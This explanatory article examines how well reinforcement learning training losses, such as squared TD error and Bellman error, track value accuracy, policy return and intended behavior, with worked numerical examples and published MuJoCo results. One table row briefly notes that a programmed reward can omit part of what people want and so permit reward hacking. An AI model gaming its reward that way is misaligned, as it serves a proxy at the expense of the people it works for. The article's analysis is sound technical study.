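# How well training losses in reinforcement learning track the behavior people want

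## What does a reinforcement learning agent minimize, and what do people want from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the *agent* learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. Engineers use it to train programs that play video games or control robots and, more recently, language models that answer questions. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. Training aims to maximize the total reward the agent collects over time.

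The training software works toward that goal indirectly, by adjusting the agent's neural networks to reduce one or more *losses*, measures of error that it can compute from a small batch of recorded steps. None of these losses is the total reward, and the total reward is itself only a programmer's attempt to write down what people want. Anyone who judges an agent by its training logs therefore needs to know how reliably a falling loss accompanies better behavior.

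### Values in a three-room corridor

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a worked example with three rooms in a row. In each room the agent can go left or right. The episode ends when the agent goes right from room 3, which leads out of the building, or left from room 1, which leads to a dead end. Leaving the building gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, each further step shrinking the reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

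$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in room 1 and walks straight to the right collects its reward on the third move, for a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The return is 0.9 from room 2 and 1 from room 3. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent in room 2 would have no reason to prefer right to left, because it could turn around later and still collect a return of 1. With $\gamma = 0$, only going through the last door would earn a nonzero return. The designer's choice of $\gamma$ therefore affects which behavior counts as best.

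The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. For the policy that always goes right, the values of the three rooms are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For an agent that flips a fair coin in every room, they are about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. The correct values therefore change when the policy changes.

A second version, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage*, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. For the coin-flipper in room 2, going right is worth about 0.60 and going left about 0.15, and the average is about 0.38. The advantages are +0.225 for going right and −0.225 for going left.

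The *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest estimated $Q$ in every state. Acting greedily on the coin-flipper's values means going right in all three rooms, which is already the best policy. In general, acting greedily on a policy's true values never gives a worse policy than the original, which is why so many algorithms estimate values. The guarantee applies to true values, but a training run only has estimates.

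### The Bellman equation and the errors built on it

Values in neighboring states constrain each other. The value of an action must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

In this equation, called the *Bellman equation*, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. For room 1 of the corridor, it is $0.81 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.9$. For the best possible policy, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ replaces $Q(s',a')$. Only the true value function satisfies the equation at every state and action, so an algorithm can look for the true values by correcting violations one step at a time, without waiting for an episode to end.

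Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, set out three ways in which an estimate $Q$ can be wrong:

- The *temporal-difference (TD) error* is the gap on one observed transition: $\delta = Q(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right)$.
- The *Bellman error* is the expected TD error at a state and action: $\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$.
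- The *value error* is the distance from the truth: $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$.

Many textbooks define the TD error with the opposite sign, which makes no difference once it is squared. A TD error can be computed from a single recorded step, while the Bellman error requires an average over everything that could happen next. The value error requires the true values, which usually can't be computed without a full model of the environment. With a simulator, researchers can approximate a state's true value by running the policy from that state many times and averaging the returns. This average is called a *Monte Carlo value*.

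Suppose someone estimates the values of the always-right policy as 0.81, 0.5 and 1. Only the estimate for room 2 is wrong, with a value error of −0.4. Its Bellman error is also −0.4. The estimate for room 1 is correct, but its Bellman error is $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.36$ because the calculation uses the wrong estimate for room 2.

The corridor also shows how odd a TD loss can look during healthy learning. Murphy follows *Q-learning*, an algorithm that moves each estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

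$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

All estimates start at 0, and the step size $\eta$ is 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it leaves through the rewarding door. Every step before that door has a TD error of zero, since $0 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0$. The last step raises the estimate for going right in room 3 from 0 to 1. The second episode raises the value in room 2 to 0.9, and the third raises the value in room 1 to 0.81. The loss was therefore zero on almost every transition before the agent had learned anything, and the larger errors appeared as it learned.

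### Whose experience the agent learns from

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes *on-policy* methods, which learn about the same policy that generates their data, from *off-policy* methods, which learn about one policy from data that another produced. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn the values of always going right in the corridor from data produced by a coin-flipper, provided that the coin-flipper tries every door in every room often enough.

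Off-policy methods can store old transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, while on-policy methods have to gather new data after each change to the policy. In both cases, the agent's actions affect the data it trains on. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an agent whose preferred action is to move left. Its training samples then come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, but if its preferred action becomes moving right, they come mostly from the right-hand side.

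### The losses in a training log

Practitioners mostly look at three losses.

**The squared TD loss of Q-learning.** With a neural network in place of a table, Q-learning minimizes the squared TD error over batches of stored transitions. The trouble is that the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so each update moves the target as well. Murphy likens this to the network "chasing its own tail", and in bad cases the estimates grow without limit. The usual remedy is a *target network*, a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the next-state estimate. If $w$ stands for the live weights and $\bar w$ for the frozen ones, the loss on a transition is

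$$L(w) = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar w}(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\right)^2$$

The software either refreshes the copy periodically or keeps it as a slow moving average of the live weights. Because the loss function changes with the copy, Mnih and colleagues, who trained agents on seven Atari games from raw pixels, wrote their objective as a sequence of loss functions, one for each iteration. A loss curve therefore connects values of different functions, and the logged loss can jump at a refresh even though the live network has not changed.

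**The critic loss.** An *actor-critic* method trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function for that policy (the critic). The critic loss is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target, such as $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ or the return observed in an episode. The actor's update uses the critic to estimate advantages. Because the critic is trained to predict the current policy's returns, the correct predictions change whenever the actor improves.

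**The policy loss.** A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy directly, making actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. With $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage, a common form is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ are the policy's weights and $N$ is the number of recorded steps. On fresh data from the current policy, the downhill direction of this loss is an estimate of the uphill direction of expected return. The height of the loss is another matter. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a tutorial with sample code, warns that the number does not approximate expected return at all.

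Some programs log a weighted sum of these terms, often including a bonus for randomness in the policy, as "loss". Stable-Baselines3's *Logger*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, has a sample printout from PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. The total loss is 0.245, the value loss 0.226 and the policy-gradient loss −0.00398. The page says of the policy-gradient loss that "its value does not have much meaning". The critic's *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that it accounts for, is 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. The mean reward per training episode is −227. A critic can predict the returns of a bad policy as accurately as those of a good one, so the 0.999 doesn't show whether −227 is a good score.

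Reinforcement learning for language models uses the same setup. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the starting state is a prompt, the policy is the model that writes a completion, and the objective is again expected return. The *Training Metrics* documentation for RLinf, a newer training framework, lists policy loss, value loss and explained variance, much as Stable-Baselines3 does.

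### From the logged loss to intended behavior

Between the number on the screen and the behavior people want lies a chain of five quantities:

**logged loss → Bellman error → value error → policy return → intended behavior**

"Policy return" is short for the expected return of the policy, written $J(\pi)$. Each neighboring pair can separate for its own reason.

| Neighbors | How they come apart |
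|---|---|
| Logged loss and Bellman error | The squared TD error includes the luck of each sampled step as well as the error in the estimate. |
| Bellman error and value error | Estimates that are wrong in the same direction in neighboring states largely cancel in the Bellman equation. |
| Value error and policy return | A greedy policy depends only on which action ranks highest, so a small error can flip a choice while a large one leaves every choice intact. |
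| Policy return and intended behavior | The programmed reward can leave out part of what people want, which opens the way to *reward hacking*. |

The corridor illustrates the third row. Adding 10 to every estimate makes the value error very large, but the greedy policy still moves right. Comparing the two families of algorithms, Murphy writes more generally that TD-style training of $Q$ is "not directly related to the expected return" of the resulting policy.

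The gap in the last row can come from an ordinary design choice. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all seven games. They noted that an agent trained this way cannot tell a large gain in score from a small one.

The policy loss does not fit the chain neatly. It bypasses Bellman error and value error, and connects to return through its gradient alone.

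### Why a held-out loss works better in supervised learning

People who come to reinforcement learning from other parts of machine learning have good reason to trust a loss curve. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "no cat", and neither the photographs nor the labels change during training. The training loss may be a smooth substitute for the error rate, but people can measure the error rate directly on examples kept out of training.

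Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call the ease of this measurement a key but perhaps under-appreciated fact. For a fixed classifier and $n$ independent held-out examples, the measured error rate lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ten thousand examples put it within about 1.4 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The size of the classifier and the complexity of the photographs do not enter the formula.

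The counterpart in reinforcement learning would be to estimate $J(\pi)$ from a held-out file of recorded episodes, but a different policy produced those episodes. The most direct correction, *importance sampling*, weights each episode by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old one, multiplying one probability ratio per step. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions by coin flip and the new policy is deterministic. Then an episode counts only if every flip matched the new policy's choice, which happens about once in a million episodes of 20 steps. The number of episodes needed therefore grows exponentially with episode length, which Jiang and Xie call the curse of horizon. Other methods avoid this by estimating value functions, but they need assumptions about the data and about the functions that the network can represent.

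Developers with a good simulator can simply run the policy and average its returns. Stable-Baselines3 reports mean reward over the last 100 training episodes by default and can also report it over separate evaluation episodes. But when the environment consists of patients, students or customers, developers hope to avoid running an untested policy.

Loss curves remain attractive because they take almost no extra work to produce. The software already computes the losses to update the networks, so developers get a new value at every update, before the agent meets a real user. A loss that grows without bound is also a useful warning. Failures without such a visible sign are harder to catch, and Rawat warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies "without diagnostic indication".

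## Does the temporal-difference loss measure Bellman error?

The squared TD loss equals the squared Bellman error only when the target on each step is fully predictable. Otherwise the loss also includes a variance term that depends on the value estimates being evaluated. As a result, the estimates that minimize this loss can be wrong even with unlimited data.

### Where the extra term comes from

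Take one state and action, and write $y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$ for the target on a sampled transition. The TD error then splits into two parts:

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - y = \underbrace{Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[y]}_{\text{Bellman error } \epsilon} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[y] - y}_{\text{luck of the draw}}$$

The luck averages to zero, so a single TD error is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error, as *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out. Squaring spoils this. The cross term $2\epsilon\,(\mathbb{E}[y]-y)$ still averages to zero, but the squared luck does not:

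$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \epsilon^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

If the state and action determine the reward, the variance comes entirely from the next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, for a smoothed version of the Bellman equation, this variance term equals the squared discount factor times the variance of the next state's estimated value. The term is therefore small whenever the estimated values of the possible next states are close together, whether or not their true values are.

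Ordinary regression also has a variance term. Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, and houses of the same size sell for different prices. The model's expected squared error is the squared distance between its prediction and the average price for that size, plus the variance of prices around that average. Sale prices don't depend on anyone's predictions, so the variance adds the same amount to every model's loss and doesn't change their ranking. But in reinforcement learning, as Jiang and Xie explain, the label contains the candidate's own estimate for the next state, so two candidates can have different amounts of label noise on the same data.

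### Wrong values with a lower loss

Suppose state $s$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 0 from $s_1$ or 2 from $s_2$. There are no choices to make, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true values are 0 for $s_1$, 2 for $s_2$ and $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for $s$.

With these true values, the target at $s$ is either 0 or 1.8. The estimate of 0.9 is off by 0.9 either way, so the squared error is 0.81. The second step has no error, so the loss is 0.81 per episode.

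If the estimates for $s_1$ and $s_2$ change to 0.45 and 1.55, the possible targets at $s$ move closer together, to about 0.41 and 1.40, and the squared error there falls to about 0.25. The second step then has an error of 0.45 in either direction, which adds a squared error of about 0.20.

| Estimates for $s$, $s_1$, $s_2$ | Squared Bellman error | Variance of the target | Squared TD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
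| 0.9, 0, 2 (true) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.9, 0.45, 1.55 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The wrong estimates have a little over half the loss of the true ones, which is, to two decimal places, the lowest loss possible. More data wouldn't help, because these losses are already averages over all possible episodes. A larger network wouldn't help, because each state already has its own freely adjustable estimate. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) concludes that squared TD error is generally unsuitable for comparing candidate value functions when transitions are random.

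Standard Q-learning avoids these wrong values because it treats the target as a constant and adjusts only the estimate for the current state and action. The estimates for $s_1$ and $s_2$ then depend only on their own rewards and go to 0 and 2, and with small enough steps the estimate for $s$ settles near 0.9. These values are correct, but the logged loss levels off at about 0.81, and a reader can't tell from that number alone how much of it comes from Bellman error and how much from randomness in the target.

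*Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) reports such a floor in continuous time. The squared residual measured from sampled transitions fell by several orders of magnitude, then fluctuated around a small positive level. The paper attributes the floor partly to estimation from limited data and partly to the variance term, which does not shrink with more samples.

### Drawing the next state twice

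Leemon Baird identified the problem in 1995 and, as Jiang and Xie recount, proposed sampling two independent next states from the same state and action. Each gives its own target, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Multiplying the two TD errors, instead of squaring one of them, removes the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a) - y_1)(Q(s,a) - y_2)\right] = \epsilon^2$$

The formula works because the two draws are independent. In the example, the true values give TD errors of +0.9 or −0.9 at $s$. The two errors have the same sign half the time, for a product of 0.81, and opposite signs half the time, for a product of −0.81. The average product is 0, which is the correct Bellman error.

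The remedy, known as *double sampling*, needs a simulator that can return to a saved state and run the same action again. Most logged data, such as hospital records, contain only one outcome for each decision. The exact same state rarely comes up twice when states are as detailed as medical histories or camera images.

In a deterministic environment, a second draw would repeat the first, so one is enough. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Saleh and Jiang that relies on this. The three-room corridor is deterministic, so the squared TD error and squared Bellman error are identical for the always-right policy. However, some variance remains if the policy picks the next action at random and the target uses that sampled action.

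Text generation also has deterministic transitions, because the next state is the text so far plus the token (a word or piece of a word) the model chose. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) adopts a method that applies the Bellman residual to a whole completion instead of to each transition. According to the paper, this avoids double sampling and allows training with one completion per prompt and no separate critic.

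### Estimating the variance and subtracting it

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, looked for a remedy that works without a simulator. They had in mind industrial control, where engineers often record a system running under an existing controller, then design a better controller in the laboratory. They assume a single recorded trajectory and no chance to collect more data.

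Their solution is to train a second function, $g$, to predict the target from the current state and action. The best possible $g$ predicts the average target, so the squared error it has left is exactly the variance. Subtracting that error from the TD loss leaves the squared Bellman error. With $\mathcal{L}(f)$ for the mean squared TD error of a candidate value function $f$, and $\mathcal{L}(g; f)$ for the mean squared error of $g$ in predicting $f$'s targets, the estimate is

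$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f) = \mathcal{L}(f) - \min_{g} \mathcal{L}(g; f)$$

In the example, the best $g$ for the wrong values predicts 0.9 at $s$, 0 at $s_1$ and 2 at $s_2$. Its remaining error is about 0.25, so the corrected loss is $0.45 - 0.25 = 0.20$. The corrected loss for the true values is $0.81 - 0.81 = 0$, which is now the lower of the two.

The correction depends on how well $g$ fits the average target. If the function class for $g$ is too limited to represent that target, $g$'s leftover error exceeds the variance, so the subtraction removes too much and a bad candidate can appear to have little Bellman error. Jiang and Xie therefore require that the class contain the average target for every candidate $f$. Under that assumption, and if the candidates include the true value function, the squared Bellman error of the selected candidate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ independent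 transitions. The search also becomes harder, because each candidate $f$ needs its own best $g$. The problem has a closed-form solution for linear functions, but Jiang and Xie consider it less clear whether the computation is feasible for neural networks.

Another approach is to avoid squaring the TD error. If it is instead multiplied by a fixed function of the current state and action, the average has no variance bias, because the random part of the error still averages to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues use this in a method for choosing between trained value functions.

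### Two processes that produce the same data

These remedies assume that the data identify the state. Neural networks often receive only a partial description of it, so two different situations can look identical. Jiang and Xie cite Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook for the limits of estimating Bellman error. The textbook's argument uses two small processes with no actions to choose.

The two-state process alternates between A and B:

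- From A, the reward is 0 and the next state is B.
- From B, there is an equal chance of a reward of 1 and a return to A, or a reward of −1 and another visit to B.

The three-state process has an extra state, B′, which looks exactly like B to the learner:

- From A, the reward is 0 and the next state is B or B′ with equal chance.
- From B, the reward is always 1 and the next state is A.
- From B′, the reward is always −1 and the next state is B or B′ with equal chance.

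Both processes produce one A followed by a 0, then some number of apparent Bs, each followed by −1 except the last, which is followed by 1. A run of $k$ Bs has probability $2^{-k}$ in both, so no amount of data is enough to distinguish them.

If the learner estimates every value as 0, the Bellman error in the two-state process is zero everywhere, because the rewards of 1 and −1 at B cancel on average. In the three-state process, B always gives 1 and B′ always gives −1, so each has a squared Bellman error of 1. The process spends a third of its time in each state, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. The squared TD loss is 2/3 in both processes, although it comes entirely from randomness in the rewards in the first and from Bellman error in the second.

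A correction of the kind that Antos and colleagues proposed cannot distinguish the two processes if $g$ receives the same observations as the learner. The best prediction $g$ can make for an apparent B is 0 in both processes, so the correction estimates the Bellman error as zero in both.

The estimates that minimize Bellman error also differ between the two processes. They are 0 and 0 for the two-state process, but for the three-state process they approach −1/2 for A and 0 for the apparent B as the discount factor approaches 1. The data therefore do not determine which estimates minimize Bellman error, and Sutton and Barto regard this as probably the strongest reason not to use Bellman error as an objective. The true value of A is 0 in both processes, so minimizing Bellman error in the three-state process would make the estimate for A worse. More generally, Fujimoto and colleagues found that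 Bellman error is weakly related to value error, even when the Bellman error covers every state and action.

### A loss with a moving target

A target network solves part of the variance problem. It computes the targets from a frozen copy of the weights, so until the copy is refreshed, the targets don't depend on the live weights. As in ordinary regression, noise in the targets then doesn't affect which weights minimize the expected loss. But each refresh changes the targets, and often their variance too.

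The earlier example with $s$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ shows the effect on the logged loss. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the live network fits its targets as well as possible before each refresh.

| Moment in training | Live estimates for $s$, $s_1$, $s_2$ | Frozen estimates for $s_1$, $s_2$ | Loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Just before the first refresh | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
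| Just after the first refresh | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 1.62 |
| Just before the second refresh | 0.9, 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.81 |

The loss is zero while the estimate for $s$ is still wrong by 0.9, and it is 0.81 once every estimate is right. Refreshing the targets is the only cause of the jump from 0 to 1.62. Losses are comparable only if no refresh happens between them, in which case a lower loss means a better fit to the current targets.

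Fitting each set of targets as well as possible doesn't guarantee that repeated fitting will produce useful value estimates. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated fitting can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization at each round, and a one-weight linear model that can represent the true values.

In a small example, one state leads to a second, which leads to itself forever, and all rewards are 0. The model estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target computed from a frozen weight $\bar w$ is $1.8\bar w$ in both states. If the data contain both states equally often, the least-squares fit is $w = 1.08\,\bar w$. Each round of fitting therefore moves the weight 8 percent further from 0, and after 30 rounds it is about ten times its starting value.

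Jiang and Xie trace the failure to targets that the model cannot represent. Here the two targets are equal, but the model's estimate for the second state is always twice its estimate for the first. A larger model may not fix this, because it also creates new possible targets, some of which it may be unable to represent.

### Two readings of the TD error

Researchers also use the term "TD error" for two quantities that can differ. Sutton (1988) described it as the difference between "temporally successive predictions", while most current software computes the difference between a target and a prediction. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, compare the two. Their *explicit* TD error is target minus prediction. Their *implicit* TD error is the change that an update makes to the prediction, divided by the step size $\alpha$:

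$$\delta^{i} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\right)$$

In a table, the implicit and explicit errors are always equal, because the update moves one entry by exactly $\alpha$ times the explicit error. In a linear model that updates on one transition at a time, the implicit error equals the explicit error times the squared length of the feature vector, the list of numbers that describes the state and action. With features $(1, 1)$, for example, the implicit error is twice the explicit error. Batches add another difference, because an update for one transition also changes the predictions for others with similar features. Rojas and Lee have no formula for the difference in deep networks.

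They measured the gap on two tasks, with four runs for each setting. On an inverted pendulum, they compared a linear model trained on single transitions with a network that had two hidden layers and trained on batches of 32. On the Atari game Breakout, they compared networks with 0.4 million and 6.7 million weights. The gap appeared even with the linear model, grew with the more complex model in both tasks, and shrank as training converged, possibly to a poor solution.

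These comparisons do not isolate nonlinearity as the cause. The pendulum experiment changed the model and the batch size together, and the Breakout experiment changed the network's size but not its number of layers. In Breakout, Rojas and Lee also used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, so dividing by $\alpha$ no longer undoes the scaling of the update. They list the optimizer and the batch size among the possible sources of the gap.

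The choice between explicit and implicit TD error matters most when an algorithm uses the error to calculate something else. Differential Q-learning, which maximizes average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, can use TD errors to update its running estimate of that average. On Breakout, Rojas and Lee started this estimate at −0.25, 0 and 0.25. Updating it with the explicit error could make it diverge and led to much lower game scores, while using the implicit error reduced the instability.

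They then tuned each method over 20 combinations of step sizes and compared the best settings over eight runs. On Breakout, the implicit error gave better early scores and more stable results than an existing workaround that used the smallest explicit error in each batch. On Pong, it gave better scores in an algorithm that subtracts the average reward from each reward, although the explicit version was also stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, an actor-critic method that used the implicit error to estimate advantages did only slightly better.

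## Does a smaller Bellman error mean more accurate values?

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether the Bellman error tracks value error when it is known exactly. They used deterministic environments and policies, which avoid the double-sampling problem. The two errors often didn't track each other, and the training method with the smallest Bellman errors was usually the least accurate. They attribute this to errors in neighboring estimates, which can cancel in the Bellman equation, and to gaps in the dataset, which leave the equation with many wrong solutions.

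### How value errors cancel

An estimate is the true value plus the value error, so $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$. Substituting this into the definition of the Bellman error gives

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \underbrace{Q^\pi(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\right]}_{=\,0} + \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

The first part is zero because the true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so the Bellman error is the value error at the current step minus the discounted expected value error at the next step.

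Two sets of value estimates can have the same average absolute Bellman error even if one is a hundred times less accurate. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and every estimate in the first set is 100 too high. The Bellman error is then $100 - 0.99 \times 100 = 1$ everywhere. In the second set, every estimate is off by 1 and is independently equally likely to be too high or too low. The absolute Bellman error is 0.01 where two neighboring errors have the same sign and 1.99 where they have opposite signs, so it also averages 1.

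The estimate with the larger Bellman error can even have the smaller value error. If the random errors grow from 1 to 1.99, their average Bellman error also grows to 1.99, about twice that of the constant overestimate, but their value error is still only a fiftieth as large. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such a pair of estimates exists for every environment and every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

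Value errors in consecutive states often have the same sign, because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs and consecutive states usually resemble each other.

### From Bellman errors back to value errors

Moving one term to the other side gives $\Delta(s,a) = \epsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$. This has the form of a Bellman equation in which the Bellman error takes the place of the reward. The value error is thus the discounted sum of all the Bellman errors that the policy will meet from here on:

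$$\Delta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s',a') \sim d^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\epsilon(s',a')\right]$$

The distribution $d^\pi(\cdot \mid s,a)$, called the *discounted occupancy*, describes how often the policy visits each state and action after starting from $(s,a)$, with less weight on later visits.

In the three-room corridor, the estimates 0.81, 0.5 and 1 had Bellman errors of 0.36, −0.4 and 0. The formula gives room 1 a value error of $0.36 + 0.9 \times (-0.4) = 0$, which is correct because the room's estimate equals its true value, 0.81.

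The signs matter in this sum, but a loss that squares each Bellman error discards them. Jiang and Xie use a version of the formula for a whole policy, in which the error in the policy's estimated return equals the average signed Bellman error over the states and actions it visits, divided by $1-\gamma$. Computing that average requires data from the policy itself, and anyone who has such data can often average the returns directly. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* points out that positive and negative errors can cancel in a signed average, so using one as a training objective may not penalize estimates that violate the Bellman equation at individual states.

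If only the size of the Bellman errors is known, the value error can lie anywhere in a wide range. Write $\bar\epsilon$ and $\bar\Delta$ for the average absolute Bellman error and value error over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Then

$$\frac{\bar\epsilon}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \bar\Delta \;\le\; \frac{\bar\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and an average Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The constant overestimate reaches the upper end. Two states that alternate forever reach the lower end if one estimate is about 0.5 too high and the other about 0.5 too low. The same bounds hold for the largest errors over all states and actions. These bounds guarantee that one network is more accurate than another only if its Bellman error is at least 199 times smaller.

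### When the data miss a transition

If the Bellman error is zero at every state and action the policy can reach, the values there are guaranteed to be correct. If the dataset leaves out any of those state-action pairs, zero error on the dataset doesn't guarantee correct values.

Fujimoto and colleagues use an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The dataset contains a single transition, from $s_0$ to $s_1$, and nothing about what happens after $s_1$. Pick any number $C$ and set

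$$Q(s_0) = C, \qquad Q(s_1) = \frac{C}{\gamma}$$

The Bellman error on the dataset is $C - \gamma \times C/\gamma = 0$, but the value error at $s_0$ is $C$, which can be a million. The opposite also happens. With $Q(s_0) = 0$ and $Q(s_1) = -C/\gamma$, the estimate for $s_0$ is exactly right and its Bellman error is $C$. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would still lack the same transition.

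Rawat works through a slightly larger case, an engine that its owner can keep or replace at low or high mileage. The policy keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, but the data contain no replacement at high mileage. Rawat sets that missing estimate 10 too high and solves the other three Bellman equations exactly, with a discount factor of 0.9. The Bellman error on the data is then zero, but the three observed estimates have value errors of 7.36, 8.18 and 9.00, on true values between about 4 and 5. Solving the equations exactly spreads the mistake because each observed estimate has to agree with a wrong one.

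### Three ways to fit a value function

To find out how much this matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues compared three training methods:

- *Bellman residual minimization (BRM)* minimizes the squared TD error and adjusts the estimates on both sides, $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s',a')$.
- *Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE)* is a form of the repeated fitting described in the previous section. A target network supplies $Q(s',a')$, so each update adjusts only $Q(s,a)$.
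- Monte Carlo regression trains the network to predict observed returns and doesn't use the Bellman equation.

The tasks used five simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. In each task, the networks had to learn the values of one fixed policy, produced by an actor-critic algorithm after 3 million training steps. The main datasets held a million transitions, and the discount factor was 0.99. Because everything was deterministic, the researchers could find the true value of a state and action by resetting the simulator to that point and running the policy once for 1,000 steps. They divided value errors by the average true value in each task, so an error of 0.25 means the estimates were off by a quarter of that average.

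With on-policy data, BRM typically had the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE and then Monte Carlo regression, but it also typically had the highest value error. On Humanoid, for example, its mean squared Bellman error was 1.11 against 45.58 for FQE, while its value error was 0.06 against 0.02. The exception was Hopper, where FQE did better on both measures. The overall ordering stayed the same when the researchers used 50,000 transitions, trained ten times longer, or measured the errors on the training data instead of held-out data.

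A million transitions can still have gaps, so cancellation might not be the only cause. The researchers also trained on a single on-policy trajectory of 1,000 transitions that ended in a terminal state, so no transitions were missing. Each cell below gives the average absolute Bellman error, then the average absolute value error in the task's own units.

| Task | BRM | FQE | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
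| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, ranking the three methods by Bellman error reverses their order by value accuracy, while on Ant the two rankings agree. Value error ranged from 0.72 to 77 times the Bellman error, so trained networks come close to both ends of the theoretical range. Plots of individual transitions show long runs of similar value errors for BRM and FQE, and such errors cancel in the Bellman error.

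### Learning from another policy's data

The gap between the two errors grew when the data came from a different policy. Fujimoto and colleagues created this data by adding noise to the target policy's actions. At noise level 0.5, half of the actions were completely random and the rest had noise added. The table gives the mean squared Bellman error, then the normalized value error.

| Task and data | BRM | FQE |
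|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96, 0.03 | 38.96, 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02, 0.36 | 1375.71, 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.3 | 0.34, 0.49 | 1219.08, 0.18 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09, 0.50 | 144.04, 0.25 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11, 0.06 | 45.58, 0.02 |
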